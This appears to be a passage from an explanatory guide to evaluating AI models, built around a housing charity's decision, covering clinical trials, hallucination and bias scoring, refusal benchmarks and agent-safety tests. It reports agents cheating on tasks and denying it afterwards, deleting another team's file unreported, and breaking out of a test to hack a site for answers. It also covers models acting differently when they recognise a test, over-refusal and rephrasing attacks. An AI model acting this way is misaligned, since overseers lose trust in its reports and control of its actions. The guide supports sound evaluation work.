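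The two sides also disagree about what would happen with real patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results, because patients leave things out. Their critics say results could be better or worse, because a model can ask for whatever is missing. The Oxford conversations suggest that both are partly right, since seven of the 16 people who started with an incomplete description later added to it and nine did not. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the model ask questions and answering them from a fixed script. That would test the model better, but finding out whether people go to hospital would require a trial with people.

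### A tool that helped clinicians, and perhaps their patients

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert that the officer has to read before continuing. An officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's possible heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Her story is encouraging, but measuring how often the tool makes such a difference requires comparing visits with and without it.

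*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians read the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging officers to use the tool. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance.

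The researchers worked at Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result. A more basic concern is that the physicians judged errors from the notes, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes could improve the ratings without changing the care.

In a trial at the same clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured what happened to patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. The notes were clearly better with the tool, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. These rates needed adjusting because patients were spread unevenly, with one clinic contributing 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. After adjustment for differences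 between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial neither established a benefit nor ruled one out.

As at Oxford, good advice often had little effect. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%, and the experts thought 71.6% of the decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A better model might not fix this, and Penda might gain more by finding out why officers disregard alerts.

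### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time. Willison describes a 2025 trial in which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 experienced software developers and randomly allowed or banned AI on each of their tasks. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%.

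METR's later results suggest that AI speeds developers up, although many people still quote the earlier slowdown. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) describes a second experiment, which started in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR now estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% among developers from the first trial, with a margin of error from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among new recruits, it estimates a 4% cut, with a margin of error from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

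METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Developers left out some tasks that they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. This left the trial with tasks on which AI made less difference. Many developers had also begun running several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer measured their output.

Self-reports are still a poor substitute for testing. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

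The result of an evaluation can depend on when people are tested. In a school trial by Bastani and colleagues, pupils who had a model's help scored higher than other pupils on practice problems, but lower on a later test without it. An evaluator who looked only at the practice scores would have recommended the tool. Performance with the model may be all that matters when the model is used to draft letters, but a school or training scheme has to measure what people can do without it.

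### Designing a trial

The housing charity's model drafts replies that an adviser checks, so its trial should compare these checked replies with the ones advisers write on their own, which tenants will get if the trustees decide against the model. The comparison could also show that the charity's present service doesn't meet its standard of one misleading reply in 100. If two in 100 of the replies advisers write on their own are misleading, a model that misses the standard might still be an improvement.

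The choice of control group can change the result. If the Oxford control group had been unable to look anything up, the models might have seemed more helpful. *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) tested 5,000 American adults before and after an internet search. Searching improved their diagnoses slightly but made no difference to their triage, so preventing the Oxford control group from searching would probably have had little effect on its choice of care.

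The charity should use real enquiries as they arrive and have a program choose at random which ones get a model draft. Advisers then can't hold back awkward cases, as METR's developers did. However, an adviser may pick up ideas from the model's drafts and use them in unaided replies, which would make the two groups of replies more alike. Agweyu and colleagues avoided this by randomising officers instead of patients, but that takes far more staff than the charity has.

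The main outcome should be the share of misleading replies, and the person who marks the replies shouldn't know which ones began as model drafts. The charity could also record how long each reply takes and ask some tenants to say in their own words what they will do next and by when.

The number of replies it needs depends on how rare the outcome is. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

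n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 5% takes about 430 replies in each group, but distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. At 100 enquiries a week, a trial to detect the smaller difference would last 46 weeks, nearly the whole year that the trustees are deciding about. The Penda trial may have been inconclusive because it was too small. The researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients in each group, and they had fewer than 4,700. The number needed is even higher because patients of the same officer tend to resemble each other.

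Before starting, the charity should write down its main outcome, its sample size and how it will analyse the results. Publishing this plan in advance is called preregistration. It prevents researchers from trying several outcomes and reporting whichever looks best, and it lets readers judge any changes against the original plan. The Oxford team, which preregistered its trial, had to replace 98 participants when the models stopped responding, and altered its rule for ending the trial.

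### When a trial is worth the wait

User trials take longer than most tests, so the model is even more likely to be out of date before the results appear. The Penda randomised trial, which PATH (2025) announced in March 2025, reported its results in summer 2026. The Oxford results came out 16 months after the last participant finished.

Most of the Oxford delay came after the experiment, though. Collecting the data took eight weeks, and paying participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900. The doctors' and researchers' time would have added considerably to this, but a company with millions of users could easily afford such a test and have results within a few months. Skipping it is hard to justify for a product that advises the public about emergencies.

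For the charity, however, even perfect information would be worth only another £2,500 after its careful test, so a trial lasting most of a year isn't worthwhile. It could instead plant errors and measure how many the advisers catch, which would take only a few days. A trial is also unnecessary if the model has already failed when tested on its own, if its output takes effect without human involvement, or if mistakes are easy to correct.

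#### What simulated users can do

Simulated users are good for finding faults. Evaluators can run thousands of conversations with them overnight and find, for example, that a new version of the model has stopped asking about dates or gives an Australian emergency number to someone in Leeds. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) recommends using them before costly studies with people, which is sensible as long as those studies follow. Its own simulated patients were useful for comparing doctors with models under the same conditions. On 60 difficult cases, junior doctors reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time and the models 27%.

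Simulated users are much less reliable for estimating how many real users will succeed. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 ran one of the triage tools, played the patient and served as a judge. A patient and a tool built on the same model may have unusually few misunderstandings, and the judge may miss the same errors they do. The researchers also had people rate the results for 40 cases. Before relying on simulated users, an evaluator should check that they fail on the same cases as real users, and repeat the check when the model or the users change.

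#### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release gives a model to a few people first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI told Medical Economics that it was limiting the number of ChatGPT Health users while it worked on safety. Penda started in 2024 with a version of its tool that officers had to request, and reviewed 100 cases. It could rate 99 of the outputs and found none unsafe, although the true rate of unsafe outputs could still be as high as about 3%. The review also showed that officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits, so Penda redesigned it to run automatically.

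Usage records alone can't show whether a tool helps, however many there are. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions on a public symptom checker where visitors chose between a questionnaire and a chatbot. Any difference in what the two groups did next might reflect differences between the people who chose each tool, rather than the effect of the tool itself.

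Choosing the early users at random solves this problem at almost no extra cost. The charity could begin with enquiries about deposits, where a mistake loses the tenant money but not their home, and provide model drafts for a random half of them. The trustees should agree in advance how many misleading replies would stop the rollout, and extend it to evictions only if there are fewer than that.

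## Testing truthfulness, bias and safety

The housing charity would learn from a staged release how many drafts mislead tenants overall. The trustees may also want to know whether the model answers with invented rules instead of "I don't know", gives worse advice to tenants with foreign names, or refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. A model with good reasoning and legal knowledge can still have any of these faults, so evaluators test for each one separately.

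### Truthfulness and guessing

Suppose two models each face the same 100 factual questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Abstained | 10 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 75% | 10% |
| Net score | 30 | 45 |

Model A is more accurate, but it guessed and gave a wrong answer on 30 of the 40 questions it couldn't answer correctly, or 75%. Model B did so on five out of 50, or 10%. When Model A gives an answer, it is wrong one time in three, compared with one time in 11 for Model B.

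Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the benchmark that made these measures popular. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law and health, and a model judge sorts the answers into four groups. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. The two main formulas are

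hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained),

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

The best net score in November 2025 was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus, which got 36% of the questions right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for December 2026 on a version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it did not answer correctly. The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, which Gemini 4 Carbon reached at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

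The next lowest rate is 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards. It can't hold much knowledge but rarely gives a wrong answer, so a low hallucination rate is not enough reason to choose a model. A high rate doesn't always justify rejecting a model. For example, a model that got 95 questions right and guessed wrongly on the other five would have a hallucination rate of 100%, yet it would make no more mistakes than Model B.

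The net score also has a flaw. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model abstaining on every question would score 0, enough to rank fourth among the 36 models they tested. It is better to compare models on accuracy and hallucination rate together.

#### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Most benchmarks score an abstention as a mistake, so a model that doesn't know someone's birthday does better to guess a date, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, than to admit it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this scoring is a large part of why models still make things up. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their benchmark scores, so they tend to keep the versions that guess.

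Their evidence includes a test of a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced the number of wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore not have used the remedy.

The traditional solution in exams is to take points off for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. Guessing raises the expected score only if p is above L / (1 + L). The net score uses L = 1, so it rewards any guess that is more likely right than wrong.

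That is too lenient for the charity, which expects to lose three times as much from a bad model as it would gain from a good one. If it applied the same ratio to single answers, L would be 3, and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Model A would then score 60 − 30 × 3 = −30 and Model B would score 50 − 5 × 3 = 35. Model A scores higher only if a wrong answer loses less than 0.4 points, as it might in a pub quiz.

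Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric". A model can then guess only when guessing is harmless. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini under ordinary scoring, although it got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained. When the prompt included the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini.

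The proposal is sensible, but the scores measure how a model behaves when told the stakes. AA-Omniscience likewise instructs models that abstaining is better than being wrong. If the charity leaves that instruction out of its prompt, it should expect more guessing than the published rates suggest.

AA-Omniscience also tests recall without any documents, whereas many professional tools work from files. With those tools, the usual worry is that the output will contain claims the files don't support. Artificial Analysis's legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, checks each piece of work against its source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. The rule is harsh, but a lawyer who has to sign the work would probably want it.

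### Bias

#### Stereotypes in ambiguous questions

BBQ, short for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether a model fills gaps in a story with stereotypes. A question in its style might describe two people, aged 24 and 78, who both applied for a flat online, and then ask who struggled with the form. The options are the younger person, the older person and "can't be determined". The last is correct because the story doesn't say who struggled.

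A clarified version adds the missing fact, for instance that the 24-year-old had to ask for help while the 78-year-old finished in five minutes. Now the younger person is the right answer, and a model that still names the older one has followed a stereotype instead of the text. BBQ also asks the reverse question, in this case who found the form easy. A model that always named the older person would give a stereotyped answer to one question and an anti-stereotyped answer to the other, and the two would cancel out.

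For ambiguous questions, the score is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name a person − 1).

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions. It correctly says "can't be determined" to 80 and names a person in the other 20, following the stereotype in 15 of them. Its bias score is 0.2 × (2 × 15/20 − 1) = 0.10. A score of 0 means its mistakes follow the stereotype as often as they go against it, 1 means it always follows the stereotype, and −1 means it always goes against it. For clarified questions, the score is only the part in parentheses.

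Scores on the two halves of BBQ need to be reported separately, because a model that always says "can't be determined" gets all the ambiguous questions right and all the clarified ones wrong. Accuracy on the clarified questions mostly measures reading comprehension. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that this accuracy rose strongly with general capability across chat models (a rank correlation of 0.77), while safety on the ambiguous questions tended to fall (−0.37). They criticise developers, including Google DeepMind, for presenting the clarified score as a measure of safety.

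#### Paired prompts

A more direct way to look for unequal treatment is to send a model the same request twice, changing only a detail that should not affect the answer. Discrim-Eval, one of the benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, does this with decisions such as whether to approve a loan or an organ transplant, and compares the results by age, gender and race.

The charity could take 200 past enquiries and make two versions of each, one signed with a typically English name and the other with a typically Nigerian one. It should use several names of each kind, because a single name may also suggest an age or a social class. An adviser then marks all 400 drafts with the names removed. Suppose these are the results:

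| | Nigerian name: misleading | Nigerian name: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **English name: misleading** | 4 | 4 |
| **English name: sound** | 14 | 178 |

Eight drafts (4%) are misleading under the English names and 18 (9%) under the Nigerian ones. Only the 18 enquiries where one draft is misleading and the other is not can provide evidence of an effect of the name. In 14 of them, the misleading draft is the one with the Nigerian name. If the name made no difference, each enquiry would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of unequal treatment. The model would also meet the charity's 5% limit for the English names but not for the Nigerian ones.

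The changed detail has to be one that shouldn't affect the advice. If a tenant mentions a disability, the law may give them extra rights, in which case identical advice would be wrong. The charity's adviser needs to decide which details are irrelevant before anyone reads the drafts.

#### Languages and groups

An average can hide poor performance for a minority. Suppose 90% of the charity's enquiries are in English and 10% are in Polish. If 4% of the English drafts and 10% of the Polish drafts are misleading, the overall rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 4.6%. The model passes, although Polish speakers are two and a half times as likely as English speakers to get a misleading draft.

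Evaluators can compare a model's performance across languages in two ways. Translating the same enquiries into Polish keeps the legal problem constant, so any gap comes from the language or a bad translation. A fluent speaker should therefore check the translations. Using real enquiries from Polish speakers measures the service they would get, but their legal problems may be harder on average, which could also cause a gap. The charity should use real enquiries to find out whether there is a gap and translated ones to find out why.

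Public scores won't help much with either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness does not exist. If there is a gap, the trustees still have to decide what to do about it. If Polish speakers wait three weeks for an interpreter, a weaker model with careful checking might still be an improvement for them. Alternatively, the charity could use the model for English enquiries only and give its advisers more time for the rest.

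#### Why stereotype scores may not predict unequal treatment

A good BBQ score is weak evidence that a model will treat tenants equally. Each BBQ question describes two people and offers "can't be determined" as an answer, so a developer can train the model to choose that answer whenever a question compares two social groups. A tenant's email is about one person, and the model has to write a reply instead of choosing from a list.

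Unequal treatment can have causes other than stereotypes. A model may give poor advice in Polish because it learned from less Polish text about housing. Conversely, a model that associates old age with trouble using computers might never show it in a letter about a deposit. BBQ helps developers find associations to correct, but buyers would do better to spend the time on a paired test of their own task.

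### Harmful requests and excessive refusals

The most common safety tests consist of requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for help making a weapon. The score is usually the share it refuses. *Safetywashing* and most later work treat a higher refusal rate as safer. This measure is useful but incomplete, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Tests of over-refusal check whether a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful. For example, a tenant who has been illegally evicted might write, "My landlord has changed the locks. How do I get back into my flat?" An overcautious model might refuse to answer because a burglar could ask something similar. OR-Bench-Hard contains 1,318 such requests. Its score does not estimate how often a model refuses ordinary questions, because every request was chosen as likely to trigger a refusal.

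Evaluators have to report both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, because a real improvement would raise one score without lowering the other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between refusing harmful requests on two benchmarks and answering the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard. A model that rises in a ranking based on harmful-request tests may therefore have become less willing to help in general.

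A poorly chosen scoring formula can hide the same problem within a single test. In R-Judge, a model labels 571 records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model identifies. In their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues calculated that always answering "unsafe" would score 0.690, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant answer 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

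The marking method can also affect the results. Some benchmarks use a program that looks for set phrases, such as "I can't help with that", and counts any reply containing one as a refusal, even if the model then gives the dangerous instructions anyway. Of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, only two were marked this way, and those two defined the factor they called contextual harm. That factor may therefore partly reflect the marking method.

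#### Attempts to get round the refusals

People who want harmful help often rephrase a request until the model complies. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often a single such attempt succeeds. For requests about biological weapons, the rate is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

A low success rate per attempt can understate the risk from repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 2.9% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower if the person repeats a failed trick, or higher if they learn from it. A rate per attempt is therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging what a determined attacker may achieve.

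### Moral dilemmas

Tests of ethics often ask a model to judge a situation or choose between two actions. If nearly everyone agrees on the answers, the score is the share of questions on which the model gives the agreed answer. If people disagree, there is no correct answer to score, so an evaluator can only measure which answer the model tends to give and whether it changes with the wording.

A high score on a test of moral dilemmas is useful evidence that a model knows what people consider right, but poor evidence of what it will do. Ren and colleagues compared ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, with MACHIAVELLI, in which a model plays text adventure games and can lie, seize power or hurt other characters to reach its goals. More capable models tended to do better on ETHICS (a correlation of 0.82) but behave worse in the games (−0.50). They were also more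 likely to repeat a user's preferred answer.

### How agents behave when they could cheat

An agent has more ways to misbehave than a chatbot. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

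The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
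| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too big to be luck, and a company choosing an agent to work unsupervised should consider it. The first two models are too close for the difference to matter. The rates don't apply to other work, because Gray Swan chose scenarios in which cheating was possible and tempting. A rate of 4.1% therefore doesn't mean that Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on one office task in 25.

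*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked, so a company can't rely on asking its agent what it did. This doesn't contradict Gray Swan's low rates, because a model that rarely cheats can still cheat at least once over a series of tasks.

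Cheating is difficult to count. The UK AI Security Institute used a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and checked the model against cases that people had found by hand. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on a model's judgment. This makes the count more reliable for the planted loopholes, but it misses cheating that uses any others.

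### Whether safety scores just measure capability

Ren and colleagues raised the best-known objection to safety benchmarks. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely it tracked the models' scores on safety benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral norms) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
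| BBQ, clarified questions | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval (unequal decisions) | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI (conduct in games) | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's view) | −0.67 |

In every row, a higher score means safer conduct. The top three correlations are about as high as the average correlation between capability tests (0.68). A developer could therefore raise a model's TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model and present the increase as an advance in safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

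The formula used to score calibration can itself create a correlation with accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. Another is right 95% of the time but always states 85% confidence, so it is off by ten points. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.06, so the worse calibrated model gets the better score because it is more accurate. In *Safetywashing*, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on one knowledge test, but a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

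Later work supports the warning about formulas but makes any single correlation look less trustworthy. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe, had a correlation of just 0.16, down from 0.85 with their first nine models. Ren and colleagues' 26 models are a bigger sample than nine, but they date from 2024 or earlier, so the same figures may not hold for today's models.

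Even if a model gives fewer false answers because it knows more, the tenant is still better off. The correlation is a problem for a developer who claims that its safety training worked, and who should compare the model with others of similar capability. It matters little to a buyer, who needs the model to be truthful but doesn't need to know why. But the buyer should look closely at the negative rows, which show faults that may be worse in more capable models.

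### Disagreement about what counts as harm

A safety score also depends on the test writer's view of what is harmful. A tenant in a mouldy flat might ask how to withhold rent. Doing so could be lawful in one place and grounds for eviction in another, and test writers might disagree about whether the model should explain or refuse. Definitions of cheating also differ. The UK AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Gray Swan also includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, so deleting another team's file could count as cheating in one test but only as carelessness in the other.

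Some test makers use an outside standard to decide what counts as harmful. Peng and colleagues list a set of 22,249 dialogues sorted into four types of crime based on international legal standards, and another benchmark built around Chinese values. Using the law settles some disagreements about harm, but much that is legal is still harmful, and using one country's values settles them only among people who share those values.

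The disagreement matters less for some tests than for others. Hardly anyone thinks a model should help make a biological weapon, for example. Two general tests of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89 in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, so differences in how their makers defined harm barely changed the ranking. Scores differ more when the tests cover different kinds of conduct. Among 18 models in the audit by Wang and colleagues, Mistral-Large tied for the worst score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it resisted 81% of attempts on InjecAgent, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads.

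A single "safety" score is therefore a bad idea even where people agree about each kind of harm. Stanford HAI adds that improving one property can worsen another, as when gains in privacy reduce fairness, and that there is no accepted way to weigh them against each other. If a benchmark's items are public, the charity can at least read 20 or 30 of them and see whether its own advisers agree with the answers.

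### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, in which case its score will overstate how safe it is in use. It may recognise a test because the questions are often tidier than real ones, with invented company names and an obvious opportunity to misbehave, or because it read about similar tests in training.

InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Since they went looking for the answers, the agents must have treated the task as a test. In August, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Both findings make it plausible that a model would change its behaviour to suit a test, but neither shows how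 often models behave better because they have recognised one.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a way to detect it. They first estimated how hard each test item was from the answers of many models. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, as does a pupil who has copied some answers. The researchers then told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either about one type of harm or whenever a certain phrase appeared. The method detected at least 80% of these cases and wrongly flagged 10% of normal models.

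That is promising, but a flag is only a reason to look more closely. If five models in 100 were behaving selectively, the method would catch about four of them and also flag nine or ten that were not. It also misses a model that is equally cautious on every item, unless the auditor has earlier results to compare. The researchers had instructed their models to change behaviour, and unprompted changes may leave fainter traces.

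A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would, just as a careful driver drives the same way with or without an examiner in the car. Bad results remain informative, since a model that cheats when it may have recognised a test is unlikely to be more honest when it hasn't, although one that treats a scenario as fiction might behave worse than it would in real life. Good results are harder to interpret because the model might behave worse when it doesn't recognise a test. Evaluators can reduce this problem by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

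The charity can do this more easily than a laboratory, because its test consists of real enquiries. It should send them using the same account and instructions as live ones, without mentioning a test. It can then compare the share of misleading drafts with the share that advisers find in the first months of use. If the live figure is much higher, the cause may be messier emails rather than the model recognising the test, but either way the trustees should rely on the live figure.

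## Measuring effects on people and society

The housing charity's tests and live checks would measure how often the model misleads tenants, but not whether tenants stop ringing advisers because a chatbot is always available, whether housing charities hire fewer trainees, or whether the charities all come to depend on the same company. These effects depend on how many people use a model and how it changes what they do, so asking the model questions is not enough to measure them.

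### Where the line falls

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, sorted social impacts with the help of thirty experts from industry, universities, government and civil society. They separated the impacts evaluators can examine in a system that has no particular use yet from those they can study only among people. The first group, at the model level, has seven categories. The last column of this table gives invented examples of effects that a model-level test would miss.

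| Model-level category | What an evaluator can examine | An effect it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Links between nationality and unpaid rent in the model's answers | Landlords turn away more foreign applicants |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Hate speech and culturally offensive material | People leave a forum full of it |
| Disparate performance | Worse answers in Polish than in English | More Polish speakers lose their homes |
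| Environmental costs and carbon emissions | Electricity for training and running the model | A town's electricity bills rise |
| Privacy and data protection | Personal data that the model repeats from its training text | A violent ex-partner finds a tenant's address |
| Financial costs | The cost of training and running the model | Small charities can't afford to keep up |
| Data and content moderation labour | Pay and conditions of the people who label data and screen harmful material | A moderator is still unwell years later |

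The five categories concerning people and society are trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider environment. The measurements proposed for these are much vaguer than those for the other categories. For trust, Solaiman and colleagues suggest running the same survey over time in several countries. Under concentration of authority, they suggest counting deployments of AI in surveillance and weapons. They call this a "brute force measure" and admit that secret uses are difficult to track.

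The model-level categories include some effects on people. Moderators' pay, for example, is counted there because their work goes into building the model, however it is later used. Environmental harm appears in both the model-level and societal categories. The division is still useful because a developer can examine all seven model-level categories before release, whereas measuring effects on jobs or trust requires data about other people. The list covers mainly harms, so the charity's trustees would have to add the benefits, such as tenants getting an answer the same day, before using it to make a decision.

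### What developers report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues checked how much developers and outsiders publish on the seven model-level categories. The paper came out in November 2025 and appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. The researchers collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They also interviewed ten people who worked for commercial and non-profit developers.

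The researchers gave each document a score from 0 to 3 in each category. For bias, a document gets 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, 1 if it merely says "we check our model for bias", 2 if it gives a result on a named benchmark, and 3 if it gives enough detail for a reader to understand and interpret the test.

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The developers' figure seems to include reports published after release, since companies averaged only 0.56 at release. Among the better-known developers, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) covered the labour of data workers and moderators.

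Part of the gap between developers and third parties comes from how the researchers found their documents. They searched for third-party papers about each category, so a paper on bias was almost certain to describe a bias test in detail, while a developer's report got a zero for every category it left out. The comparison is good evidence that developers leave a lot out, but weaker evidence that third parties are more thorough when both cover the same category.

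The scale measures how much detail a developer reports about a test, regardless of the test's quality. A developer that fully described a poor bias test would get 3, while one that ran an excellent test but published only the result would get 2. The study did not cover effects on society, so the last column of the table would be blank even with a perfect score.

Reporting has also declined. For environmental costs, the average fell from 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for 11 models released three years later. For bias, it fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. Some quarters include only a few models, but Reuel and colleagues found declines within companies too. Meta described its bias tests well for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release in the sample.

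#### Gaps of method and gaps of incentive

A developer may not report an effect because nobody knows how to measure it or because it would rather not publish the result. More research helps only with the first problem. Reuel and colleagues think poor methods explain much of the missing reporting on privacy and moderation labour. They blame incentives for the missing reporting on the environment, since developers used to report it. One interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. Another said evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator.

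This is too generous to developers on labour. It is hard to measure what months of reading violent material does to a moderator, but a company can find out how many moderators it or its contractors employed, where they lived and what they earned. Environmental impact, by contrast, is hard to measure because it depends partly on where the data centre is, and some developers rent their computers from suppliers that won't reveal the location. With bias, both measurement and willingness to report are problems. One interviewee said that bias depends too much on context for the existing tests, and another admitted playing it down because of the political climate.

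Outside researchers can run bias tests, but they can't see a company's payroll or electricity records. More third-party research will therefore do little to improve reporting in the categories where it is weakest.

### Emotional reliance

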